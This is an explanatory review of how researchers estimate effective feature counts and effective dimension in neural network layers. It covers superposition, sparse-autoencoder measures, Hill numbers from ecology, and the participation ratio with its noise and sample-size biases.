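# Effective feature counts in neural networks: using them as proxies for representational complexity and testing their validity

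## What a feature count would mean and why there is no agreed way to obtain one

An effective feature count is an estimate of how much a layer of a neural network represents, expressed as a number of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, use feature counts to compare layers, whole networks and stages of training. They have no list of the features in a network of realistic size, so they cannot count them directly. Every published figure comes from an indirect calculation, and the choices made in that calculation change the figure, sometimes by a lot.

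### Neurons, directions and superposition

A network processes its input layer by layer. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value for a given input. These values are the layer's activations, and the number of neurons is its width, N. A layer with 512 neurons represents every input as 512 numbers, or equivalently as a point in a 512-dimensional activation space.

Counting neurons does not give a feature count, because although some neurons respond to exactly one feature, many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any one neuron. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A space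 of N dimensions has room for only N mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and a network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature present on the same input.

To show that superposition occurs, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature had a weight that set how much its reconstruction error counted in the training loss. When every feature was present on every input, the network kept the five with the largest weights and dropped the other fifteen. When the features were sparse (absent from most inputs), the network kept more than five, along overlapping directions. Its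 output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and this filtered out part of the interference caused by the overlap. A version without the ReLU never kept more than five.

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition on their own. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons and two features. At first each feature has its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. So counting the properties each neuron responds to does not count features either.

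The usual tool for finding feature directions in a trained network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It converts the N activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero on any one input, then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of learned directions. Each entry in the longer list is a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on latent activity. Researchers choose the dictionary size before training, so the number of latents does not by itself show how many features the network has. A given latent also may not match a feature of the network.

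### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues assessed fifty open questions that earlier authors had posed about superposition and interpretability. They judged that three of them, including "How many features does a model have?", need a more explicit target before anyone can answer them. An example small enough to work by hand shows why.

Take a layer with a single neuron and two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The neuron stores the difference:

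$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

How many features does this neuron represent? To answer, someone has to try to recover the features from $h$. Any procedure that does this is a decoder, and the standard score for its work on one feature is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the feature}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery. A score of 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

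Start with a ReLU decoder, which returns $\text{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. If only $f_1$ is present, $h$ is 1 and the decoder gets both features right. If only $f_2$ is present, $h$ is −1 and it gets both right again. If neither is present, $h$ is 0 and the decoder correctly reports nothing. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0 once more. That happens with probability $p^2$, and the squared error for each feature is then 1, so the mean squared error is $p^2$. The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, which gives

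$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 0.1$ this is about 0.89, at $p = 0.01$ about 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

If only linear decoders are allowed, which multiply $h$ by a constant and add another constant, the best possible score is the squared correlation between the feature and $h$. The covariance of $f_1$ with $h$ is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$, so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2 for any $p$. A linear decoder cannot filter out the negative values of $h$ that $f_2$ produces, so even the best one leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

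The cap of one half on each feature's score depends on the weights used to store the features. If the neuron stored $f_1$ alone, a linear decoder could recover $f_1$ perfectly and $f_2$ not at all. For $h = af_1 + bf_2$, the best linear scores are $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ and $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$. These add up to 1, so no choice of weights gets both features above one half.

The number of features that this one neuron represents then comes out as follows.

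| Required R² | ReLU decoder, p = 0.1 | ReLU decoder, p = 0.01 | Best linear decoder, any p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The neuron's weights are the same in every cell. A researcher who tested it only with linear probes (linear decoders trained to detect one named property) and required 80% of the variance would report that it represents neither feature. That would be wrong if the question was whether the information is there.

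One way to choose a decoder is to ask what the network itself can do with the activations. Elhage and colleagues argue that features stored as directions are useful because a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum, adds a constant and typically applies a ReLU or a similar function, so it is a decoder of the kind that succeeds in the example. This is a decent argument for favouring that class of decoder, but it is not decisive, because later layers can combine several such steps. Shi and colleagues note that a computation spread over several layers need not stay within the class, and that a network may use a feature without ever reconstructing its value to the required accuracy. Conversely, a decoder may recover a property that plays no part in the network's output. The number of features a decoder can recover may therefore differ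 from the number the network uses, and counting the latter requires experiments that alter the features and observe the output.

The count also depends on the inputs, as the two ReLU columns show. In another example from the survey, three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is present at a time and its value is positive, a ReLU decoder recovers all three exactly from two dimensions. If all three are present with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one. Whether the layer "has" three features therefore depends on how often that combination occurs.

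### Which features are on the list

In the examples, someone supplied the features in advance. Nobody does that for a trained network, which raises the further problem of granularity. A network that handles pictures of dogs might represent "dog", or "beagle", "poodle" and "terrier", or all four.

Whether a property can be decoded linearly does not settle whether it should count as a separate feature. Suppose a linear decoder recovers the three breeds exactly. If those are the only breeds in the data, it also recovers "dog", which is the sum of the three. It likewise recovers "beagle or poodle" and every other grouping, giving seven properties from three directions. With 100 breeds there would be more than 10^30 groupings. A sensible count therefore needs a rule, from outside the decoder, for which groupings to count separately.

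Definitions of a feature have not so far supplied a rule for counting features. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and committed to none, though they wrote with one in mind, that features are what a sufficiently large model would represent with individual neurons. This is appealing, but "sufficiently large" does not settle how finely to divide features, since a larger model might well have neurons for breeds where a smaller one has a neuron for dogs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) instead defines a feature as any numerical function of the input text, independent of any network. This definition is precise and suits the paper's mathematics, but it permits a list of features of any length.

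The main measure in use for effective feature counts from SAEs comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. A wider dictionary can divide a broad latent into several narrow ones, which is known as feature splitting. The paper concedes that it is then unclear whether the SAE has found features or created them.

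Some properties do not fit the assumption that each feature is one direction. Shi and colleagues review work on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in which the days of the week lie around a circle in a two-dimensional part of activation space. One could correctly count this as one feature (the day), two (the dimensions it occupies) or seven (one for each day).

### What a layer could store and what it does store

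There are much firmer answers to the related question of how many features a layer of N neurons could store under the best possible arrangement, and people sometimes quote those answers as if they were feature counts. Garg and colleagues studied this question with a fixed list of m features, of which at most k are present on any one input.

They distinguish two claims that earlier writers often ran together. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear decoder can recover the features from that sum. If only the first has to hold, and the decoder may be as elaborate as one likes, older results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a width on the order of

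$$k \log(m/k)$$

is enough. The decoder in that case solves an optimisation problem for every input: among all the feature values that would produce the observed activations, it picks the set with the smallest total magnitude. If a linear decoder must do the job, Garg and colleagues prove that a width on the order of $k^2 \log m$ suffices and that one cannot do much better, since any arrangement needs at least the order of

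$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log(m/k)$$

The sufficient width comes from a simple construction that uses random feature directions of length 1. When the layer is wide enough, any two of these directions can overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$. With at most k features present, none with a value above 1, the interference on any one reading then stays below $k \cdot \varepsilon/k = \varepsilon$. The lower bound is harder to prove because the decoder's directions may differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues show that when the layer is too narrow, some decoder direction must overlap with many feature directions at once, and enough of those overlaps have the same sign to produce an error larger than allowed.

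If the number of features present at once, k, is fixed, the number of storable features grows exponentially with width for both the elaborate decoder and the linear one, so width alone sets almost no practical limit on a feature count. Doubling k roughly doubles the width the elaborate decoder needs and roughly quadruples the width the linear decoder needs.

A decoder that resembles a real neuron, with a weighted sum followed by a ReLU or similar function, falls between these cases, and the sources differ on how much is known about it. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to binary features that a linear rule must classify correctly, and conclude that adding a constant and an activation function does not significantly raise the number of features a layer can store. Shi and colleagues cite this work but still list the exact widths for this kind of decoder as unresolved, because the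 upper and lower limits would have to refer to the same inputs, activation function and measure of error. The ReLU helped more in the one-neuron example because the $R^2$ score averages over inputs, so a rare failure barely lowers it. Garg and colleagues instead require the decoder to succeed on every permitted input, and the ReLU decoder fails that test when two features are allowed at once, since it misreads the input on which both are present.

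Estimates of capacity depend heavily on the method used. In the single-author preprint *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) estimated how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model with 4,096 dimensions. He inferred how much overlap the model tolerates from its token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to vocabulary items, and set the threshold at the mean similarity between pairs plus two standard deviations. He then used an optimiser to pack sets of up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible, fitted a formula to the results and extrapolated to about 40 million directions. The classical formula for random vectors gives about eight, or 277 with a constant that Guha fitted to simulated random vectors. Both are far below the 32,000 vocabulary items that the model already has to represent.

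The figure of 40 million is more than a thousand times the size of the largest set in the fit, and it depends exponentially on the overlap threshold. The same method gives a model with 8,192 dimensions a capacity of about 240 million directions at a threshold of 0.05 and 200 trillion at 0.09. Guha calls the absolute values unreliable and recommends them only for comparing models. The number of directions also differs from the number of usable features, because a decoder may be unable to untangle a sum of many directions even when each pair barely overlaps.

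Even knowing a layer's exact capacity would not tell us how many features it stores after training. In the experiment with 20 features and 5 neurons, the capacity stayed the same, but the number of features the network kept varied from five upwards depending only on how sparse they were. To measure the stored number directly, one would fix a list of features, a required accuracy, a type of decoder and a set of inputs, and count how many of the listed features the decoder recovers at once. Shi and colleagues define such a quantity, the packing degree, as the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder recovers to the required accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. In the one-neuron example, the packing degree is 2 for sparse features and an unrestricted decoder. In the literature they surveyed, Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for any trained network,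 chiefly because nobody has an independently justified list of a trained network's features.

### What a substitute number can support

Researchers therefore calculate a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the construct, which is what they want to know but cannot observe directly. The construct here is representational complexity, roughly how many different things a layer represents. Bereska and colleagues use the effective number of SAE latents, F, as their proxy and compute it from how evenly activation is spread across the dictionary. Another common proxy, effective dimension, is computed from the covariance of the activations and needs no SAE. A proxy is useful to the extent that it rises and falls with the construct. This needs separate evidence, because a well-defined calculation produces a number even when that number is unrelated to the construct.

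The evidence needed depends on the claim. Suppose that, by some definition everyone accepts, layer A has 600 features and layer B has 300. A proxy might support the claim that A has 600 features (an absolute count), that A has twice as many as B (a ratio), or only that A has more than B (an order).

Claims about absolute counts, ratios and order fail under different errors. Suppose the true counts are 600 in A and 300 in B. If the SAE splits every feature into three latents and all latents carry equal activation, the proxy returns 1,800 and 900, so the absolute counts are badly wrong but the ratio is still 2. If the SAE instead adds 200 spurious latents to each layer, the proxy returns 800 and 500, which lowers the ratio to 1.6 but preserves the order. If the SAE merges features in A and splits them in B, the proxy can return 400 and 450, which reverses the order. A claim about the order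 between networks is the least demanding of the three, but it still requires the distortions in the two measurements to be similar enough not to swap the results. Using the same SAE settings for both does not by itself guarantee this.

Bereska and colleagues describe F as a "proxy for representational complexity rather than literal feature count". They say that changing the SAE's settings changes F's absolute values, but that relative differences between networks measured under identical settings are still meaningful. Even with a perfect SAE, F is not designed to equal the number of features in the ordinary sense. It gives less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active, so in their illustration a network with 1,000 interpretable features might have an F of only 50.

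Bereska and colleagues' position is hard to reconcile with one of their uses of the measure. They divide F by the number of neurons to get features per neuron, ψ, and define superposition as a ψ above 1, which depends on the absolute value of F. If a larger dictionary raised F by half for reasons unrelated to the network, a layer with a ψ of 0.8 would move to 1.2 and count as being in superposition without any change in its weights. They allow in a footnote that absolute values may be meaningful in sufficiently constrained settings. Their evidence is from small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, where F stayed close to the number of neurons as they compressed the network, and performance dropped sharply once they compressed it further. This is some reason to take the boundary at 1 seriously for those two tasks. A language model has no comparable point of failure to check against,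 so it is safer to compare one layer's ψ with another's than to ask whether either exceeds 1.

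## Choosing a formula that turns unequal shares into an effective number

Any comparison of F between layers depends on the formula that turns unequal shares into one number. For an SAE, each share is one latent's fraction of the total latent activation. Ecologists worked on the same problem for species, where each share is one species' fraction of the individuals in a community. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, uses the great apes to show how a plain count can mislead. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of the individuals are human, so there is effectively only one species.

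Ecologists handle unequal shares by calculating the effective number of species, which is how many equally common species would give the same value on a diversity index as the real community. *Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) sets out this conversion for the commonly used indices. An effective number of 3.4 means that, by the chosen index, the community is somewhat more diverse than one with three equally common species.

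### Hill numbers

The result depends on the index, but Hill, in *Diversity and Evenness* (1973), showed that three popular indices belong to one family and differ only in how far they include or ignore rare species. For shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, the Hill number of order q is

$${}^qD = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

where the sum runs over the nonzero shares. The researcher chooses q, which can be zero or any positive number.

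At q = 0 every nonzero share adds 1 to the sum, however small it is, so the result is a plain count. At q = 1 the exponent would involve dividing by zero, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches

$${}^1D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy and the formula that Bereska and colleagues use for F. At q = 2 the Hill number is $1/\sum p_i^2$, which is also the formula for the participation ratio when the shares are shares of variance.

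All three can be read as averages. If a component has a share of 1/8, its reciprocal, 8, is the number of components there would be if they all had that share. A Hill number is an average of these reciprocals, weighted by the shares, and q sets the kind of average. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) equivalently describes a Hill number as the reciprocal of an average share. For shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the reciprocals are 2, 4, 8 and 8.

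| Order | Kind of average | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | arithmetic | 0.5×2 + 0.25×4 + 0.125×8 + 0.125×8 | 4 |
| q = 1 | geometric | 2^0.5 × 4^0.25 × 8^0.125 × 8^0.125 | 3.36 |
| q = 2 | harmonic | 1 / (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.125² + 0.125²) | 2.91 |

The arithmetic mean of a set of numbers is never below their geometric mean, which is never below their harmonic mean. The effective number therefore never rises as q goes from 0 to 1 to 2, and it stays the same only when all the shares are equal. A large drop means that a few components dominate.

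Moving from order 0 to order 1 can greatly reduce the effective number. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found 21,000 active latents (order 0) but an F of 5,600 (order 1), about a quarter as many.

### Why entropy itself is a poor scale

Shannon entropy is not proportional to diversity, but researchers often report it without taking the exponential. Jost compares a community of 8 equally common species with one of 16. Most people would call the larger community twice as diverse, but the entropies are 3 and 4 bits. In another of his examples, entropy falls from 4.5 to 4.1 (in natural units) after a treatment. This seemingly small change corresponds to a fall from 90 effective species to 60.

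Hill numbers avoid this because they have what ecologists call the doubling property. Suppose two communities are equally large, have the same effective number D at some order q, and share no species. Pooling them halves every share, so each community contributes $(1/2)^q D^{1-q}$ to the new sum, and the total is

$$2 \cdot (1/2)^q \cdot D^{1-q} = (2D)^{1-q}$$

Raising this to the power 1/(1−q) gives exactly 2D. At q = 1, pooling adds ln 2 to the entropy whatever its starting value, so its exponential doubles. Jost credits the doubling property to Hill and proves it for every order.

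Ratios of raw diversity indices can be badly misleading. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 different ones in Indonesia. Each community holds half of the pooled diversity, so the ratio of average community diversity to pooled diversity should be 0.5. Effective numbers give this ratio at every order, but Shannon entropies give 0.85 and Gini–Simpson indices (the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to different species) give 0.99.

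He found the same problem in survey data on 11,696 butterflies from the canopy and understorey of a South American rainforest, where most species strongly preferred one level. The Gini–Simpson ratio was 0.95, which suggests that the two levels hold nearly the same species. After conversion to effective numbers, the ratio was 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected for two communities with no species in common. So a statement such as "layer A represents twice as much as layer B" at least has a consistent meaning for Hill numbers, but not for entropies.

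The doubling property also has a drawback when the list of components is in doubt. Jost illustrates the property by splitting every species into males and females and treating the halves as separate species, which doubles the effective number. Feature splitting in an SAE inflates F in the same way. When only one component splits in half, the order-1 number grows by a factor of $2^s$, where s is that component's share. Splitting a component with a share of 0.01 adds less than 1%, and splitting one with a share of 0.6 adds about 52%.

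Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, account for similarity by replacing each component's share with the combined share of that component and those similar to it, each weighted by its similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, three species have shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and a taxonomist then divides the largest into two equal species. The ordinary order-1 number rises from 2.45 to 3.72, but if the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, the adjusted number is only 2.53. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) applies this approach to machine learning and lists the neglect of similarity among the main limitations of Hill numbers outside ecology. Users of the method still have to decide how similar two components are, and Leinster and Cobbold accept that there is no standard way to do this. F does not adjust for similarity, so it treats two nearly identical latents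 as entirely different.

### When the order reverses a comparison

The choice of q matters most when it changes which of two layers has the larger effective number. Let set A have one component with a share of 0.5 and fifty with a share of 0.01 each, and let set B have five components with a share of 0.2 each.

| Order | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 51 | 5 |
| q = 1 | 14.1 | 5 |
| q = 2 | 3.9 | 5 |

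One component holds half of A's total, and the reciprocal of its share is 2. Fifty small components split the other half equally, and the reciprocal of each one's share is 100. The geometric mean of 2 and 100 is 14.1, while the harmonic mean is 3.9. The fifty small components supply 87% of A's entropy but only 2% of its sum of squared shares. The ranking changes at a q of about 1.7.

Reversals like this are common in field data. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the effective number against q, and they call the resulting curve a diversity profile. A community whose profile lies wholly above another's is more diverse at every order. If the profiles cross, which community is more diverse depends on q. In published counts of seabed animals at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, they found that the profiles crossed for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. A Caribbean reef had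 three fewer coral species in a 2005 survey than in a 1996 one, but its effective number was two to three species higher at every order from 1 upwards, because the remaining species were more evenly balanced.

A claim that one layer has more effective features than another therefore needs a stated q, or a profile that shows the ranking holds across orders. This costs almost nothing, since anyone who has computed F already has the shares. Leinster and Cobbold note that the values at orders 0, 1, 2 and infinity usually indicate the shape of the whole curve. (At infinity the Hill number is 1 divided by the largest share.)

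Very different sets of shares can also give the same effective number. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. They asked 15 models for such metaphors and used another model to label what each response compared time to. Among the 617 responses that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the rest were spread over many smaller groups. The order-1 effective number was still 1.86, close to the 2 that two equal clusters would give. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore interpreted the effective number together with the largest share.

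### Is Shannon entropy the uniquely right choice?

Bereska and colleagues mention the other orders but argue that order 1 is the principled choice. They list five properties that a feature count should have, and claim that together these single out Shannon entropy up to a constant multiplier. Most of the properties narrow the choice of formula much less than that.

Additivity is the requirement that the entropies of two independent sets add up when the sets are combined. It holds at every order because each combined share is a product $p_i r_j$, which makes the sum of the q-th powers the product of the two separate sums, so the effective numbers multiply and their logarithms add. Continuity, meaning that a small change in the shares produces a small change in the result, holds at every order above 0, as does the requirement that equal shares give the highest value.

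Bereska and colleagues word the monotonicity property to mean that adding a feature with positive probability always increases the count. Read literally, the property fails for Shannon entropy and holds only at order 0. For example, five equal components have an effective number of 5, but adding a sixth that takes 90% of the total lowers the order-1 number to 1.63. A weaker version, in which six equal components must score higher than five equal ones, holds for every Hill number and so cannot help to choose between them.

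The remaining criterion, coding optimality, does pick out order 1. Suppose someone draws a unit of activation at random and has to report which latent it came from, using as few bits as possible on average. For shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the best code uses 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, an average of 1.75, which is the entropy. Raising 2 to the power 1.75 gives the effective number, 3.36. In the comparison above, reporting the component takes at least 3.8 bits on average for A and 2.3 for B, so A is more diverse by this standard.

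But we can equally well measure diversity by the probability that two random draws come from the same component, $\sum p_i^2$, whose reciprocal is the order-2 number. This probability is 0.255 for A and 0.2 for B, so B is now the more diverse. Both calculations are exact, and the coding theorem does not show that average report length measures representational complexity better than the chance of a repeat does.

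Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons needed to encode the features without interference, but the coding theorem does not support this interpretation. The theorem concerns the bits needed to encode a source that produces one symbol at a time. If four features can occur in any combination, a linear readout without interference needs four perpendicular directions, even when the shares give an F of 3.36. In that setting, the order-0 count matches the number of neurons needed.

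The chain rule is a sounder basis for showing that Shannon entropy is unique. It requires that when components fall into groups, the total entropy equals the entropy of the group shares plus the average entropy within groups, weighted by those shares. In the four-component example, the component with a share of 0.5 can form one group and the other three a second. The group shares contribute 1 bit. The second group has internal shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so its entropy is 1.5 bits, and its weight of one half reduces its contribution to 0.75 bits. The total is 1.75 bits, as before. Leinster sets out how the chain rule characterises Shannon entropy. Additivity is a much weaker requirement because it covers only the case where every group has the same internal shares, so the weights make no difference.

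The chain rule is a good reason to use order 1 for dividing a total into parts. Jost shows that at order 1 the effective number for a pooled region is always the product of a within-community number and an effective number of distinct communities, even if the communities differ in size. At other orders, how to define these two numbers is disputed when the sizes differ. However, order 1 is the only order that satisfies the rule because the rule weights each group in proportion to its share. Someone who thinks a rare feature should count as much as a common one has no reason to accept that weighting.

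Jost also defends order 1 as the only order that favours neither rare nor common species, since it weighs each exactly by its frequency. In a network, this treats all units of activation equally, but not all features, because a latent with a hundredth of another's activation gets far less weight. Order 0 is better suited to an inventory of everything a layer can represent, though it gives full weight to any spurious latent that is active even once. To describe what dominates a layer's activity, order 2 is more suitable. Leinster proves that a set of natural requirements leads to the whole family of Hill numbers, not to a single member, and he regards no choice of q as right or wrong in itself. Order 1 is a reasonable convention for F and has mathematical advantages, but how much a rare feature should count depends on what the researcher wants to know.

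## Measuring effective dimension from activation covariance

Effective dimension estimates how many directions a layer's activations vary along. Like F, it turns unequal shares into an effective number, but each share is a fraction of the variance. It takes much less compute than F because it doesn't require training an SAE, but it cannot exceed the layer's width. Noise, small samples and a few neurons with unusually large activations can change it several-fold.

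### From activations to a number

Run P inputs through the network and record the layer's N activations for each, which gives a table with P rows and N columns. For a language model, this includes choosing a position in the text, because the model has separate activations at every token (a word or piece of a word). Then subtract each column's mean and calculate the covariance matrix C. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and its other entries hold the covariance of each pair. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix are the variances along N perpendicular directions between which the activations are uncorrelated. The participation ratio is

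$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{(\text{sum of the diagonal of } C)^2}{\text{sum of all squared entries of } C}$$

The second form gives the same answer without requiring eigenvalues. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 9 and 1. The first form gives 10²/(81 + 1) and the second gives 10²/(25 + 25 + 16 + 16), both of which equal about 1.22.

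The main alternative to the PR is the effective rank, which *The Geometry of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) credits to a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after each is divided by their sum. For eigenvalues of 9 and 1, it is 1.38. The effective rank and the PR are the Hill numbers of order 1 and order 2, so the PR is never larger than the effective rank.

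Leaving out the centring step can make the PR badly wrong. Suppose the activations vary equally along 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, around a mean 30 units from the origin in some other direction. The PR should be 100. Without centring, the mean effectively adds a direction with a variance of 900, and the PR comes out at 1.2. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, also describe a different kind of centring, which subtracts each input's mean across the neurons. This measures the structure of the neurons' covariation and generally gives a different number. Centring each neuron is the right choice for studying how a layer represents a set of inputs.

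### A ceiling at the layer's width

The activation covariance of a layer with N neurons has N eigenvalues, so neither measure can exceed N, and neither can detect superposition. In the earlier example of three recoverable features at 120 degrees in a plane, the PR and the effective rank are both 2 if exactly one feature is present at a time and all three are equally likely, because the variance is then the same in every direction of the plane. A value close to N does not indicate superposition either, because a layer of 100 neurons has an effective dimension of 100 if it represents 100 independent, equally variable features with one neuron each, and about 100 if it represents 1,000 features along evenly spread directions.

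If a layer's activations are a noise-free weighted sum of feature directions, its effective dimension is a lower limit on its number of features. A weighted sum of m directions cannot spread the activations over more than m dimensions, so such a layer with an effective dimension of 90 must have at least 90 features.

The measures are also useful for detecting collapse, where a network's activations occupy very few directions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a small language model that differed only in random initialization and data order. The five that trained successfully had average PRs of 98 to 107 over their first five layers, while the three that trained poorly had averages of 30 to 46. Two of those three each had a collapsed layer, with PRs of 2.2 and 1.1 out of a possible 768.

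A low PR can also accompany a better-organized representation. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained networks to predict where an agent on a line would be after a given move. The inputs gave each position an arbitrary label that carried no information about which positions were neighbours. When training included only short moves, the networks predicted correctly without representing the line. With long enough moves, the PR of the last hidden layer fell sharply because the activations became arranged along the line. Interpreting a fall in effective dimension therefore requires separate evidence about what the network has lost or learned.

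PR and effective rank ignore the size of the spread, so multiplying every activation by ten changes neither. In the study of metaphors by Schaeffer and colleagues, "time" was one of the least diverse of twelve topics when judged by how similar the responses were, but one of the two most diverse by both measures. The many metaphors comparing time to a river were close together, but the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

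The choice of token position can change which model has the higher PR. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured three openly available language models on 240 texts each.

| Position | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control token just before the answer | 14.7 | 8.6 | 10.3 |
| Last token of the request | 62.8 | 42.4 | 97.3 |
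| Average over the request's tokens | 40.4 | 32.7 | 26.7 |

Llama comes second, first or last depending on the position, so a single figure for "the model's effective dimension" has little meaning without one.

### Noise inflates the number

Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons has ten true directions with a variance of 1 each, and every direction also contains noise with a variance of 0.01. Ten eigenvalues are then 1.01 and the other 990 are 0.01. Their sum is 10.1 + 9.9 = 20, and the sum of their squares is about 10.2 + 0.1 = 10.3, so

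$$\text{PR} = \frac{20^2}{10.3} \approx 39$$

The noise is a hundred times weaker than the signal in any one direction, but it spans so many directions that it doubles the total variance. This quadruples the numerator and hardly changes the denominator. The noise inflates the effective rank much more, to about 194, because the entropy gives more weight to the many small eigenvalues.

Noise can affect measurements of networks as well as brain recordings, even though a trained network normally produces the same activations for the same input. It appears when the rows of the table are themselves estimates. Each of Oskin's rows was an average of a layer's activations for one token across different contexts. An average over few contexts is imprecise, and the error adds roughly equal variance in every direction. The amount depends on how much a token's representation varies with context, and that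 variance differed by a factor of 700 among the eight models. Noise could therefore have produced differences in PR between them.

Oskin checked for the effect of noise with a split-half cross-covariance. The method divides the contexts into two halves and averages each token's activations within each half. For every pair of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself, it then calculates the covariance between the first neuron's averages in one half and the second neuron's averages in the other. Errors that are independent between the halves cancel on average, while real differences between tokens remain because they appear in both. The method then averages the resulting matrix with its transpose and calculates the PR as before. The correction changed the PR of every model by less than 1, so noise does not explain the gap between the successful and failed models. Chun and colleagues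 use the same principle for recordings in which every input is presented twice.

### Too few inputs deflate it

Sampling error works in the opposite direction. Consider 1,000 independent neurons, each with a variance of 1, whose true PR is 1,000. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, the covariance between two neurons is not exactly 0 but varies around 0 with a variance of about 1/1,000. The matrix has almost a million such entries, so their squares add up to about 1,000. The squared diagonal entries add roughly another 1,000, and the PR is

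$$\frac{1{,}000^2}{1{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 500$$

The effective rank of the same sample is about 607.

Chun and colleagues derive a general approximation. When the table includes all the layer's neurons, it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

Brain recordings require a further term because they capture only some of the neurons. The formula assumes that inputs produce activations of similar overall size and that both P and the true PR are large. It implies that getting within 10% of the true value takes about nine times as many inputs as there are effective dimensions. With 200 inputs, layers with true PRs of 100 and 400 would have measured PRs of 67 and 133, so a fourfold difference would look like a twofold one. If the layers are measured with different numbers of inputs, their order can reverse. The first layer's measured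 PR would be 91 with 1,000 inputs, and the second's would be 80 with 100.

Chun and colleagues propose correcting this error by leaving out self-pairs, in which an input is paired with itself. For activations with a mean of zero, the sum of the squared entries of C equals the squared dot product of two inputs' activation vectors, averaged over all pairs of inputs, including self-pairs. In the example of 1,000 independent neurons, a self-pair contributes about 1,000,000, while a pair of different inputs contributes about 1,000. One pair in every thousand is a self-pair, which is enough to double the average. Leaving out the self-pairs brings the denominator back to 1,000 and the PR to 1,000. Real data also need centring, which the full estimator handles by averaging over sets of up to four different inputs. A small bias remains because the PR is a ratio of two estimates. The correction does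 not carry over directly to the effective rank, which depends on logarithms of the eigenvalues rather than on simple products of activations.

Chun and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data with 50 true dimensions and recovered that number over a wide range of sample sizes. They also applied it to Llama 3, using the same 483 sentences in nine languages and recording activations at the last token of each sentence. As they reduced the number of sentences, the ordinary PR fell while the corrected one stayed almost constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary PR was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. A small sample may therefore be enough for a rough comparison between the layers of one model. The corrected estimator is clearly better for anything more precise, and its code is public.

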